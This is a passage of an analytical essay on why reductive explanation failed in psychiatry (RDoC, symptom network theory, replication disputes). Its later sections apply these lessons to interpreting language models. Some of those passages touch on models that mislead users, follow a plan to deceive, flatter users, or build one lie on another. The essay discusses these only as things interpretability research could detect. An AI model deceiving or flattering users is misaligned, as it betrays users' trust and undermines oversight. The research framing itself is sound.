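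Morris and colleagues describe a study that shows the difference this can make. Researchers asked patients with various anxiety disorders to imagine scenes that frightened them personally, measured their heart rate and startle response, and divided them into five groups by the strength of the reaction. The people whose lives anxiety disrupted most reacted least. Diagnosis matched this ordering only modestly. About 70% of the most reactive group had a specific fear such as a phobia, and a similar share of the least reactive group had a more diffuse condition such as generalized anxiety.

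The 2010 paper that introduced RDoC, quoted in Psychiatry at the Margins' *RDoC more than a decade later*, also said that mental disorders "can be addressed as disorders of brain circuits", meaning connected groups of neurons. Researchers were to start from the circuits and work upwards to symptoms and downwards to genes and molecules. So RDoC combined two ideas that one can accept separately: that the DSM's categories are poor, and that better ones will match brain circuits.

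### Insel's announcement and his later verdict

Few people outside the field had heard of RDoC until Insel posted about it in April 2013, a few weeks before the American Psychiatric Association published the fifth edition of the DSM. He called the manual "at best, a dictionary". Its strength was reliability, meaning that clinicians used the same terms in the same ways, but it lacked validity because its diagnoses rested on consensus rather than on any laboratory measure. NIMH would therefore be "re-orienting its research away from DSM categories". A clinical trial might recruit everyone in a mood clinic, for example, instead of only those who met the criteria for major depression. Insel admitted that nobody yet had the data to build a diagnostic system on biology, and RDoC was a framework for collecting it.

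Journalists and bloggers reported that NIMH had abandoned the DSM. About two weeks later, Insel and Jeffrey Lieberman, the association's president-elect, issued a joint statement calling the DSM and NIMH's RDoC "complementary, not competing". Psychiatric News' *Lieberman, Insel Issue Joint Statement About DSM-5 and RDoC* (2013) reports that they agreed the DSM, along with the World Health Organization's classification, was still the best information available for diagnosing patients, though no longer sufficient for researchers. Insel had softened his position on the manual, but the leaders of both organizations now agreed that mental illness would be best understood as "disorders of brain structure and function".

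Insel left NIMH in 2015 after spending most of a $20 billion budget on neuroscience and genomics over 13 years. According to a newspaper article that the Center for Genetics and Society excerpted, he wrote in his book *Healing* (2022) that he should have been able to help "bend the curves for death and disability" and had not. He told NPR's *In 'Healing,' a doctor calls for an overhaul of the mental health care system* (2022) about a talk he gave in 2015 on stem cells, autism genes and the biology of stress. One man in the audience had a son with schizophrenia who had been hospitalized five times and jailed three times. He told Insel that their house was on fire and Insel was "talking about the chemistry of the paint".

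Insel mainly blamed the delivery of care rather than the science. He told NPR that the country had done well on the science and badly at getting treatment to people with serious mental illness. Undark (2022), in a review of the book, found that he regretted none of his funding decisions, but described him as disappointed that he never got what he most wanted, a biomarker for depression or a molecular target for schizophrenia. Those were scientific goals that better clinics would not have achieved.

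### The objections

Many critics thought NIMH had chosen the answer before doing the research. If researchers assume that mental disorders are circuit disorders, a study can show which circuit is involved but not whether circuits are the right place to look. Some features of mental illness also seem hard to study this way. "One cannot study in rats the belief that one is worthless," the psychologist Howard Berenbaum wrote in a passage that Morris and colleagues quote.

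Morris and her co-authors, who include Bruce Cuthbert, long the head of the project, reply that RDoC was never reductionist. They say its designers chose "units of analysis" over "levels of analysis" to avoid suggesting that some kinds of measurement are more basic than others, and that measuring biology does not make behaviour less important. They also give a person's development and environment a prominent place. But Psychiatry at the Margins points out that the 2010 paper used the phrase "levels of analysis" and called neural circuitry the primary focus, while the phrase "brain disorder" appears nowhere in the 2022 paper. The defence is therefore reasonable for the later version of RDoC, but less so for the one Insel announced. RDoC also still requires evidence of both a behavioural function and a neural circuit for each construct, so a well-established psychological function with no known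 circuit would not qualify.

A second objection concerns the constructs themselves. Insel complained that the DSM's categories came from expert consensus, but RDoC's constructs came from expert workshops. Morris and colleagues concede that the criteria for admitting a construct can "reasonably be critiqued as under-specified". A group that NIMH convened to recommend tasks for measuring the constructs found that many tasks lacked data on normal performance and on whether a person gets a similar score twice. *An examination of the language construct in NIMH's research domain criteria* (Elvevåg, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) called for rethinking that construct because of problems with how researchers measured language. *A data-driven latent variable approach to validating the research domain criteria framework* (Quah, Jo and colleagues) checked the domains against 84 maps of brain activity during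 various tasks, because recent studies had suggested that RDoC was too broad or too vague for the circuits it was meant to capture.

RDoC's defenders answer that the constructs are only examples, which researchers should revise as evidence comes in. NIMH has already reorganized the reward domain, and Morris and colleagues worry that people rely on the grid too much. This openness to revision is a good answer to the charge of dogmatism, but it also makes RDoC very hard to refute, because researchers can replace any construct that fails to match the biology.

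### What RDoC has produced

By 2022, grants awarded under 17 RDoC funding calls had led to more than 1,000 papers. NIMH had never stopped funding studies of DSM diagnoses, but a growing share of its grants cut across them. *Research Domain Criteria in NIMH Grants Characterized Using Large Language Models* (Perlis, 2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to classify 8,897 NIMH grants from 2003 to 2023, worth $17.7 billion. The share that cut across diagnoses rose by about 1.1 percentage points a year, but the period starts seven years before RDoC, so we can't tell how much of the rise RDoC caused. The cross-diagnostic grants produced about 2.4 more publications each than other grants, after adjustment for funding and other differences, but their odds of leading to a patent were 63% lower. Patents are a crude measure of usefulness, and fewer than 3% of all the grants led to one.

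Some of the new groupings predict what happens to patients. Researchers sorted children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder into mild, exuberant and irritable groups based on their emotional traits. The irritable children's symptoms were the most persistent, and the grouping predicted clinical outcomes better than the standard measures. This supports the idea that the DSM's categories are too coarse. It gives less support to the idea about circuits, because the researchers based the groups on emotional traits, not on the children's brains. Morris and colleagues say it is also uncertain whether new ways of classifying patients will give a clearer genetic picture than the current diagnoses.

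*Application of the research domain criteria in early-phase clinical development* (Magaraggia, Di Cesare and colleagues, 2026) reports that no regulator has approved a treatment developed explicitly on RDoC principles. Aticaprant, a drug that blocks a type of opioid receptor, came closest. NIMH-backed researchers tested it against anhedonia, the inability to feel pleasure, in people with various mood and anxiety disorders. They first used brain scans to confirm that tolerable doses blocked nearly all the receptors. In an eight-week trial, the drug then increased activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, while patients anticipated winning money, and patients reported more pleasure than those on placebo. A further trial, in people with major depression whom standard antidepressants had not helped enough, was also encouraging. But the large final-stage trial was stopped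 in March 2025 because the drug was not working well enough.

Magaraggia and colleagues think the return to the old categories was part of the problem. The final trial recruited people with a DSM diagnosis of major depression and judged the drug mainly by a general depression scale, so it could have missed a benefit specific to anhedonia. They may be right, but the encouraging trial before it also recruited by DSM diagnosis. A similar drug, navacaprant, failed in a final-stage trial that included a pleasure scale among its main secondary measures. Another depression drug, ALTO-100, also missed its main goal when researchers tested it in patients selected with a biomarker. These failures hardly support RDoC, but they are only weak evidence against it, because any of the drugs might have failed for reasons unrelated to diagnosis.

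RDoC's defenders say it is too early to judge. They never intended it as a diagnostic manual, and they set no date for finishing it. But in 2013 Insel described a decade-long project that was "nothing less than a plan to transform clinical practice", and by that standard it is late. *New diagnosis in psychiatry* (McGorry, Hickie and colleagues, 2025), which Cuthbert co-wrote, compares RDoC with two other alternatives to the DSM and concludes that "none is yet fit for purpose".

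Regrouping patients by function may also not be enough, even with better constructs. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) note in *Bridging the translational gap in systems neuroscience* that compulsive behaviour can result either from an overactive circuit between the frontal cortex and the striatum or from weak inhibition by the prefrontal cortex. Conversely, an overactive amygdala can accompany generalized anxiety, panic disorder or a phobia. A researcher who drops the DSM and recruits people by how compulsive they are may therefore end up with another mixed group. To split it correctly, she would need to know the mechanisms that the new grouping was supposed to help her find. Better categories may still be necessary, because researchers can't find a shared mechanism in a group of patients who don't have one. RDoC has not shown that better categories are sufficient, but it has not been a clean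 test either, because its own constructs are in doubt.

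## Could a disorder be a network of symptoms with no single cause?

People on both sides of the argument about the DSM have mostly assumed that a patient's symptoms share an underlying cause, as when an infection causes both a fever and a cough. The network theory of mental disorders, developed by Denny Borsboom and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam, instead holds that a disorder is a set of symptoms that cause and sustain one another, with no single underlying cause. If that is true of depression, researchers who looked for the one abnormality behind it were looking for something that doesn't exist, and neither better scanners nor better categories would have helped.

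### How one symptom could lead to another

*Major Depression as a Complex Dynamic System* (Cramer, van Borkulo and colleagues, 2016) describes how an episode might develop. Someone who sleeps badly for weeks becomes tired. The fatigue makes it hard to concentrate, which leads to low mood, and the low mood leads to self-reproach. That makes five symptoms, enough for a DSM diagnosis of major depression. People may differ in how easily one symptom sets off the next. In the paper's example, Tim feels tired after one sleepless night and Carol only after four. The theory predicts that people like Tim, whose symptoms are strongly linked, are more vulnerable to depression.

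Such chains could also explain why so many people have two disorders at once. Fatigue, poor concentration and irritability are all symptoms of generalized anxiety disorder, so the sleepless person may end up with that diagnosis too. In *The Small World of Psychopathology*, Borsboom, Cramer and colleagues (2011) took 439 symptoms from the DSM's fourth edition and linked any two that belonged to the same diagnosis. Of these symptoms, 208 formed one connected cluster. The fewer steps between two disorders in this network, the more often people had both, with a correlation of −0.72 across 28 pairs of disorders. But the links were based on the manual, and Borsboom and his co-authors acknowledge that its writers had relied partly on which symptoms tend to occur together, so some of the agreement was to be expected.

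It is also unclear what belongs in the network. Borsboom's original theory includes only the symptoms in diagnostic manuals, but Jones, Heeren and McNally (2017), in *Commentary: A network theory of mental disorders*, think this is too narrow. They would also include thoughts, and even biological measurements, if there is evidence that these play a causal role of their own. In panic disorder, for example, people often take a racing heart as a sign that they are about to die. This misinterpretation isn't a symptom in the manuals, but it connects a fast heartbeat to the fear of dying, and each panic attack can strengthen it. Including such causes makes the theory more plausible but less distinctive, since few psychiatrists deny that many causes interact.

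### Three symptoms that keep each other going

Researchers usually represent symptoms as nodes and draw a line, or edge, between two of them if one helps to predict the other even when all the remaining symptoms are known. If insomnia and poor concentration occur together only because both go with fatigue, there is an edge from each to fatigue but none between the two. For symptoms that are either present or absent, the standard choice is the Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets. Hoekstra, de Ron and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the dynamics of idiographic network models to the network theory*, give the probability of any combination of symptoms as

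P(x) = exp(Σ τᵢxᵢ + Σ ωᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ) / Z

Here xᵢ is 1 if symptom i is active and 0 if it is not, τᵢ is the symptom's tendency to be active on its own, and ωᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between symptoms i and j. The second sum runs over all pairs, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. So, given the state of the other symptoms, symptom i is active with probability σ(τᵢ + Σ ωᵢⱼxⱼ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

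Suppose the symptoms are insomnia, fatigue and low mood, every τ is −3 and every ω is 2.5. If k of the other two symptoms are active, a symptom is active with probability σ(−3 + 2.5k). The last column of the table gives the corresponding probabilities for a person with weaker links.

| Other symptoms active (k) | Chance of being active, links of 2.5 | Chance of being active, links of 1 |
|---|---|---|
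| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 38% | 12% |
| 2 | 88% | 27% |

Suppose that night-time construction work keeps a healthy woman awake for a month. While the noise causes her insomnia, her chances of fatigue and of low mood each rise from 5% to 38%, and once she has one of them, her chance of the other is 88%. Suppose she has both when the construction ends. Her chance of insomnia is then 88%, whereas it would return to 5% if only noise affected her sleep. Each of the other two symptoms also has an 88% chance when the remaining two are present. The episode can therefore continue without the noise, and a doctor who looked for its present cause would find only the three symptoms.

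She will still recover at some point, because each symptom has a 12% chance of lapsing, and when one lapses, the chance that each of the other two stays active falls from 88% to 38%. If each day's symptoms depend on the previous day's in this way, she takes a little over nine days on average to reach a day with no symptoms, compared with just over one day if the symptoms weren't linked. With links of strength 1, a symptom is more likely to be absent than present even when both of the others are active, so the episode soon fades.

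Cramer and colleagues ran a larger version with 14 symptoms, using link strengths they estimated from a survey of 8,973 twins. They then made all the links weaker or stronger. In the weak network, several symptoms sometimes appeared together and went away by themselves. The strong network quickly became depressed and never recovered. When they added outside stress and slowly varied it, the strong network became depressed at a stress level of about 2, on an arbitrary scale, but recovered only once stress had fallen to about −4. This effect, which physicists call hysteresis, would explain why solving the marital problems that set off a depression may not be enough to end it.

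The simulation shows only that symptoms could sustain a depression in this way. Its link strengths came from comparing different people at one time, but the theory is about what happens within one person over time. Researchers have since asked patients to report their moods and symptoms several times a day, to check whether people with more severe problems have stronger links. According to Hoekstra and colleagues, many of these studies found this association and others found none. One study found the association in a group's average network but not in individuals' networks.

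Some of this confusion comes from the statistics. In the model researchers most often fit to such diaries, every variable fluctuates around a fixed average. Hoekstra and colleagues point out that such a model can't have separate healthy and depressed states, and that stronger links make moods more variable, not more severe. Even the Ising model behaves as the theory predicts only for some settings. If researchers code an absent symptom as −1 instead of 0, strengthening the links makes the healthy state more stable as well. So the mixed results don't refute the theory, but its most direct prediction remains largely untested.

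### Does a network block reduction?

In 2019 Borsboom, Cramer and Annemarie Kalis argued in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* that mental disorders are not brain disorders, and that their network structure blocks reductive explanation. The journal published the article with 29 commentaries.

Even if a disorder is a network of symptoms, it might still be reducible, because each link might have a biological explanation. Cramer and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the link between insomnia and fatigue might be shorthand for events in the body's regulatory systems, and that nobody knew for certain what the links were. A reductionist could therefore accept the whole network and try to explain it link by link. Borsboom, Cramer and Kalis argued against this by appealing to the meaning of symptoms, multiple realization and the environment.

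Many symptoms are about something, a property that philosophers call intentionality. A man who believes his neighbours are spying on him keeps his curtains closed. We understand the connection because we know what the belief is about, and a description of his neurons would not mention neighbours or curtains. In *Networks, intentionality and multiple realizability*, one of the commentaries, Eronen and Bringmann (2019) reply that a sophisticated reductionist can grant all of this and still say that beliefs are only a useful way to describe and predict what people do, while brain states are the actual causes. A false theory can predict well, as Ptolemy's system, in which the planets circle the Earth, did for centuries.

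Eronen and Bringmann think the antireductionist would have to show that changing what a symptom is about, with everything else held fixed, changes another symptom. That is difficult. If a friend convinces the man that the neighbours have moved away and he opens his curtains, his brain has changed along with the content of his belief, and the reductionist can say that the change in his brain made him open them. Even if she accepts that beliefs are real causes, she can still expect neuroscientists to explain beliefs eventually.

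According to the multiple realization argument, if the same symptom corresponds to different brain states in different people, there is no single brain state to reduce it to. Eronen and Bringmann answer with an example. If fear of heights is brain state X in John and brain state Y in Mary, then John's fear reduces to X and Mary's to Y, and each has a complete biological explanation. Similarly, physicists regard temperature as reducible even though it takes a different form in a solid, a gas and a plasma.

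I find no good reply to this as a point about explanation, but this kind of local reduction is much less useful in a clinic. A scan that detects X will miss Mary's fear. If the fear is different in every patient, a researcher who has explained John's still has to start again with everyone else. So multiple realization doesn't rule out reductive explanation, but it is a serious obstacle to finding biomarkers.

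Links between symptoms can depend on the environment. Heavy gambling and debt are both symptoms of gambling addiction, and the first leads to the second only because casinos charge people to play. If roulette were free, the link would disappear without any change in the gambler's brain. Borsboom, Cramer and Kalis conclude that the roulette table is part of the disorder's mechanism. De Boer, de Bruin and colleagues (2021), in *The Network Theory of Psychiatric Disorders*, ask what else would then count. If the table is part of the disorder, gambling laws and entry tickets might be too, and the person who sells someone opioids might be part of that person's addiction. A factor can affect a disorder without being part of it, and philosophers disagree about how to decide which factors are parts.

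Wherever the line is drawn, the example counts against any explanation that cites only what is inside the patient. It is still compatible with explanation by parts and their interactions, because a mechanism can include objects outside the skull. De Boer and colleagues accept that the network theory fits this broader kind of mechanistic explanation, provided researchers can take the system apart and work out what each component contributes. That may be impossible when symptoms continually affect each other in loops. An explanation might then have to cite a property of the whole network, such as how densely its symptoms are linked. De Boer and colleagues consider it an open question which kind of system a mental disorder is.

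Replying to their commentators, Borsboom, Cramer and Kalis observed that almost all of them agreed that mental disorders are not brain disorders in the usual sense. They also qualified some of their own claims about meaning, multiple realization and the environment. This reply doesn't fully answer Eronen and Bringmann, who are sympathetic to the conclusion but doubt that the arguments establish it. Eronen and Bringmann also note that philosophers had used the same arguments long before anyone drew a symptom network, so one can accept the arguments and reject the network theory, or the reverse.

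### Do the estimated networks replicate?

A clinician who wanted to use a symptom network would need to know which links are real. Forbes, Wright and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence that psychopathology symptom networks have limited replicability*, estimated networks of depression and anxiety symptoms in two similar surveys, each of about 9,000 people. Networks of simple correlations were stable, but those that control for other symptoms, which researchers use to look for direct links, were not. Only 13% to 21% of the links appeared consistently across these networks, and 44% of the symptoms ranked as the "most influential" on at least one measure in at least one network. Forbes and colleagues suspected that much of the instability came from errors in measuring individual symptoms, often with a single question.

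Borsboom and other network researchers reanalysed the same data and reached the opposite conclusion. In *False alarm?* (2017), they reported that all the networks replicated very well and said that Forbes and colleagues had implemented some methods incorrectly. They also objected to comparing different types of network, since these measure different things and needn't agree. In the surveys themselves, interviewers skipped many of the symptom questions when a person's first answers suggested no disorder, which strongly distorted the correlations.

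Forbes and colleagues maintained their position in *Further evidence that psychopathology networks have limited replicability and utility*, calling the case against the networks conclusive. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Reliability and Replicability of Psychopathology Network Characteristics*, helps explain how two groups could disagree so completely about the same data. Two networks can look very similar on a global summary, such as the correlation between all their link strengths, and still differ in the details that researchers interpret, such as which symptom is most central. A therapist deciding whether to treat a patient's insomnia or her worry first would need those details.

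*Statistical Evidence in Psychological Networks* (Huth and colleagues, 2026) supports caution about those details. It reanalyzed 293 networks from 126 published papers and calculated a Bayes factor for every possible edge. A Bayes factor of 10 means that the data are ten times as probable if the edge exists as if it doesn't. A third of the edges had inconclusive evidence, with a factor below 3 in either direction. About half had weak evidence, and fewer than 20% had strong evidence, with a factor above 10 for or against the edge. Larger samples gave firmer results. The researchers say the published networks are too uncertain for anyone to rely on individual edges, though this does not make the networks wrong.

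More data can fix that problem. It would not tell anyone whether the symptoms cause each other.

### Why correlations can't settle the matter

If insomnia and fatigue tend to occur together, one may cause the other, or something else may cause both. Statisticians usually represent the second possibility with a latent variable, a hidden quantity such as the severity of a person's depression. *Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks* (2026) explains that in a common-cause model, the symptoms are independent of one another once the hidden variable is fixed. *Network Psychometrics* (Epskamp, Maris and colleagues, 2016) shows that a standard class of latent-variable models gives exactly the same probabilities for the observed symptoms as Ising models, which are networks in which symptoms act on each other directly.

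The three-symptom example shows how this works. Let s be the number of active symptoms. There are then s(s − 1)/2 active pairs, so the probability of a given combination is proportional to

exp(−3s + 2.5 · s(s − 1)/2) = exp(−4.25s + 1.25s²)

The links between symptoms produce the squared term. *Three representations of the Ising model* (Kruis and Maris, 2016) removes such terms with an identity that the mathematician Mark Kac used for the same purpose. If θ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, then exp(1.25s²) equals the average of exp(1.58θs), where 1.58 is the square root of 2.5. After this substitution s is no longer squared, and for any fixed θ the expression splits into a separate factor for each symptom, so the symptoms are independent given θ. Each is active with probability σ(−4.25 + 1.58θ).

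So θ can serve as a hidden severity. For the probabilities to match, most people must have a θ near 0, where each symptom has about a 1% chance of being active, and a smaller group must have a θ near 4.7, where the chance is about 96%. Both models then predict that about 68% of people have no symptoms, 10% have one, 6% have two and 15% have all three. No survey of these symptoms at a single time, however large, could distinguish between the models.

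Kruis and Maris add a third explanation that fits equally well. Unrelated symptoms can appear linked if researchers study only people in whom the symptoms together led to some outcome, such as referral to a clinic. *Inverse generalised spin models of answers to questionnaires* (2026) reports that a network model can also find meaningful structure in data produced by a common cause. A network model that fits well is therefore not evidence for the network theory over the other explanations.

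Correlations can still rule out some versions of each theory. The equivalence may require several hidden variables, but a psychiatrist who believes in one underlying disease is committed to only one. If a single severity drives every symptom, two symptoms stay associated even when all the other observed symptoms are held constant. In a sparse network, where many pairs have no direct link, many of those associations disappear. *Latent Variable Models and Networks* (van Bork, Rhemtulla and colleagues, 2019) presents a statistical test based on differences of this kind. The test can favour a sparse network over a single common cause, but a model with more hidden variables could still fit the same data.

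An intervention can distinguish between the two models of the three symptoms, even though they agree on all the survey data. If doctors could eliminate insomnia in everyone without directly affecting anything else, the models would make different predictions about how many people would have fatigue.

| Share of people with fatigue | Network | Common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before treatment | 23% | 23% |
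| People who happen not to have insomnia | 7% | 7% |
| Everyone, after doctors eliminate insomnia | 7% | 23% |

Curing insomnia removes one of the causes of fatigue in the network, but in the common-cause model it removes only a sign of the hidden severity and leaves people as tired as before. Similar experiments could help show whether a language model's bad traits share one cause or sustain one another.

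It is hard to change just one symptom in a patient. A sleeping pill may affect mood directly, so an improvement in mood wouldn't prove that better sleep was responsible. De Boer and colleagues make the same point about peer support groups, which can encourage people to take their medication but also give them company and things to do. Some symptoms may be impossible to treat separately, since it is hard to imagine a treatment that relieves low mood but not loss of pleasure. Feedback is another problem, because fatigue and stress can bring the insomnia back during the experiment.

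Both accounts can also be partly right. An illness or a bereavement might start several symptoms at once, and the symptoms might then keep each other going after that cause has stopped acting. Treating insomnia would help such a patient even though her symptoms began with a common cause, so researchers would need to know when in the episode she was treated to interpret the treatment's success.

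## Why did reduction fail in psychiatry, and which reasons carry over to neural networks?

The third premise of the argument from psychiatry is that whatever made the search for localized causes fail in patients is also present in language models. Researchers have offered at least six explanations of the failure. Borsboom, Cramer and Kalis (2019) defend three of them in *Brain disorders?*, the article that started the dispute over whether symptom networks block reduction. All six can be partly right, but they lead to different predictions about a system in which researchers can read and change every activation.

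| Why reduction failed | Who holds this | What it predicts for a system with full access |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements were noisy and mostly correlational | Insel and Cuthbert | Localized causes turn up once measurements are exact |
| Diagnoses mix different conditions | Insel and the designers of RDoC | Causes turn up only after researchers sort the cases correctly |
| Many causes each have a small effect | Border and Keller | Researchers get a complete but very long list of causes |
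| The same symptom has different physical forms | Borsboom and colleagues | An explanation of one system may fail in the next |
| Symptoms sustain one another | Borsboom and colleagues | No single part is behind all the symptoms |
| Symptoms depend on meaning and surroundings | Borsboom and colleagues | A complete record of the inside is still not enough |

### Exact measurements

Borsboom and colleagues cite Insel and Cuthbert as researchers who expect better equipment and more participants to produce a reductive explanation eventually. They have a point, since a psychiatrist who finds unusual neurotransmitter levels in depressed patients can't easily tell whether the levels caused the depression or resulted from months of poor sleep, little food and no exercise. To find out, she would have to repeat the period before the episode in the same patient with different levels, which is impossible.

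In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that researchers can observe a neural network exactly, reproduce experiments perfectly, and intervene at any point. If a model misleads a user, a researcher can rerun the conversation with one activation changed. If she also fixes the random choices used to pick each word, any difference in the output is due to her change.

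Borsboom and colleagues note that anyone who rejects mind–body dualism should expect every behaviour to have some neural correlate, so finding one is not evidence for reductionism. The same holds for language models. Apart from random word choice, a model can't give two different answers unless its activations differ somewhere. Its activations must therefore differ in some way between honest and dishonest answers, and researchers have to find out whether that difference is simple and whether it is the same each time.

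Psychiatry's history also suggests that reduction failed for reasons beyond poor instruments. In the 1880s, students of the German psychiatrist Wilhelm Griesinger tried to reduce psychiatry to the study of diseased brain tissue, according to a historical account that Gregory Miller (2018) quotes in slides for a talk. The breakthroughs they expected never came, and critics such as Emil Kraepelin looked for other approaches. Researchers have since acquired brain scanners and cheap ways to read the genome, but for depression they have mostly found that the effects are small. If noise had been hiding large effects, one would expect these tools to have revealed them.

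### Full access without understanding

Even complete access to a system doesn't guarantee understanding it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They chose it because engineers already understand it at every level. Another team had photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors are connected, accurately enough to simulate it running video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

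In one experiment they disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling some of the others stopped only one game, because each transistor is part of a simple circuit, such as one that adds two numbers, that one game may need to start and another may not. A neuroscientist might mistake one of these for a "Donkey Kong transistor", although no transistor is specialized for Donkey Kong. The experiment correctly identified which transistors each game needed, but it gave a misleading idea of what they do. An analysis of the wiring also sorted transistors into several types, although the chip has only one physical type.

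An engineer would explain the chip as repeating a cycle in which it fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then changes a stored number or exchanges data with the rest of the system. The neuroscience methods revealed plenty of structure in the data but not this explanation.

The experiment is mainly a warning about methods, since people designed the chip and a short explanation of it exists. Jonas and Kording think their results would have been more meaningful if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation instead of running a whole game. Interpretability researchers can come close to this by writing pairs of prompts that differ in only one respect. But they don't know in advance that a short explanation of the network exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable unless humans can understand the algorithms a network uses to handle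 new cases, a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They acknowledge that a model may sometimes have memorized its answers or rely on "bags of faulty heuristics".

The same problem arises in biology, in the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans* reports that researchers have mapped the connections among all 302 neurons of the hermaphrodite worm, yet can't predict from them how the nervous system as a whole produces behaviour. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons in the heads of 113 worms, one neuron at a time, and recorded how the others responded. They compared the responses of 23,433 pairs of neurons with a simulation based on the wiring. Overall, the simulation was less accurate than guessing the average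 response for every pair. Adjusting the strength and sign of each known connection to fit the data improved the agreement, but it was still poor.

One reason is that worm neurons also release molecules that drift to cells the neurons aren't connected to. In mutants that lack much of this signalling, the wiring was a somewhat better guide. The philosopher William Bechtel argues that this kind of chemistry does much of the brain's information processing, so connections alone do not determine what a neural circuit does. His essay appears in Strappini, Couch and colleagues' collection *Evidence for reductionist or anti-reductionist approaches of mental processing* (2024). By contrast, researchers explain artificial networks mainly by their weighted connections.

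The worm is therefore a weaker analogy for a language model than it seems. Its wiring diagram leaves out chemical signals and often the strength and sign of a connection, while a model's weights and code specify everything its computation uses. Randi and colleagues also found that the responses they measured predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the wiring did, which is a reason to intervene on a system as well as map it. The microprocessor is better evidence that access isn't enough for understanding, because nothing about it was hidden.

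### Mixed categories and many small causes

Categories that mix cases with different causes are as much of a risk in language models as in patients. A model may give a false answer because its training data contained a mistake, because it guessed, because training rewarded agreement with users, or because it is following a plan to mislead. Averaging over all four would obscure the differences between them, even if every recording were perfect. But interpretability researchers can check a proposed way of dividing the cases much more easily than psychiatrists can. They can disable a suspected mechanism and see whether the false answers stop in one group of cases and continue in the others.

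Small causes are harder to deal with. Suppose a trait is the sum of n independent causes with equal variance. Each cause then has a correlation of 1/√n with the trait. If there are 1,000 causes, the correlation is about 0.03, and each cause accounts for 0.1% of the variation. A researcher with exact measurements could find all 1,000, but the explanation would still have to list them all, and removing any one would barely change the trait. If a model's tendency to flatter users works like this, it has no localized explanation.

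In a transformer, however, many small contributions can add up along a single direction in the residual stream, and a researcher may be able to read or remove the total without tracing its sources. Doctors can't raise or lower a patient's polygenic score. A population-level explanation could therefore give researchers much more control than psychiatrists have, even if localization failed for the same reason as in depression.

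This assumes that the causes simply add up. *Permissive and instructive causality* argues that psychiatric disorders are often problems of what the mathematician Warren Weaver called organized complexity, in which the elements interact in such a way that studying each one separately can't fully explain the result. In disorganized complexity, by contrast, a great many elements vary more or less at random, and statistics can predict their overall behaviour.

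### Loops, multiple realization and meaning

Symptoms that sustain one another are an example of organized complexity. A transformer has less room for such loops than a brain. While it computes a prediction, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so a later component can't affect an earlier one. A loop requires the model's output to become part of its input. For example, a lie in the model's output becomes part of the conversation it processes next, and may lead it to generate another lie consistent with the first. Researchers can test for this by replacing the first lie with a true statement and letting the model continue.

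Multiple realization also has different consequences for a model. Borsboom and colleagues compare mental states to money. A dollar can be coins, a note or bits in a computer, so nobody can find out what money is by analysing the chemistry of banknotes. Eronen and Bringmann think a separate explanation for each system is enough for reduction. Such an explanation is more useful to an AI developer than to a psychiatrist, because millions of people may be using identical copies of one model, and an explanation of one copy applies to all of them. It might not apply to the next version, though, and even a single model may produce the same behaviour in different ways on different prompts.

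Borsboom and colleagues claim that even perfect knowledge of the physical processes behind a symptom network would not reveal the pattern in it, because the pattern depends partly on what the patient's thoughts are about and on the patient's surroundings. In their example, an amount of handwashing that is excessive in a Western country may not be excessive in a country with an Ebola epidemic. A similar problem arises for neural networks, even with full access to their internals. A model that writes "the bridge is safe" may have exactly the same activations whether or not the bridge cracked this morning, so examining the activations could not show that the sentence is false.

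A false statement need not be deceptive. Whether a model is deceiving a user depends partly on what is inside the model, such as whether it represents a bridge as unsafe while telling the user that it is safe. A researcher would need evidence from outside the model to work out what the representation is about, such as which texts activate it. She could then change the representation and see whether the model's answer changed. A part of the model can be a cause even if interpreting it requires outside information.

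### Where reduction worked

The search for physical causes has also had clear successes. One is the explanation of general paresis, a late stage of syphilis that caused delusions, dementia and paralysis and was usually fatal. *Reframing "Treatment-Resistant" as "Difficult-To-Treat"* (John Miller, 2026) cites a review that found the disease accounted for 5% to 10% of first psychiatric admissions before antibiotics. In the 1920s, more than a fifth of patients in American psychiatric hospitals had late-stage syphilis. The bacterium *Treponema pallidum* causes the disease, and penicillin, introduced in the 1940s, made it treatable and often preventable.

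Anti-NMDA-receptor encephalitis often begins with paranoia or hallucinations, so many patients first see a psychiatrist. Seizures, abnormal movements and loss of consciousness may follow. In 2007 the neurologist Josep Dalmau and colleagues traced the illness to antibodies against a receptor for the neurotransmitter glutamate. In some patients an ovarian tumour triggers the immune reaction. Most patients improve substantially if doctors remove any tumour and suppress the immune attack.

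People with narcolepsy fall asleep during the day, and many suddenly lose muscle tone when they laugh. Patients who have these attacks of weakness have usually lost most of the brain cells that produce orexin, a molecule that helps keep people awake. Doctors can detect this loss by measuring orexin in the spinal fluid, and drugs that stimulate orexin receptors have reduced both the sleepiness and the attacks in trials.

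Each of these diseases has one cause that is present in nearly all patients and can be detected without relying on the mental symptoms. Treating it, or replacing what is missing, affects many symptoms at once. Borsboom and colleagues consider independent detection essential to a reductive explanation, and laboratory tests can identify the syphilis bacterium without any information about delusions. The diseases also have distinctive physical signs, such as paralysis, seizures or sudden weakness. These helped doctors separate the patients from others with similar mental symptoms, so mixed categories were less of a problem from the start.

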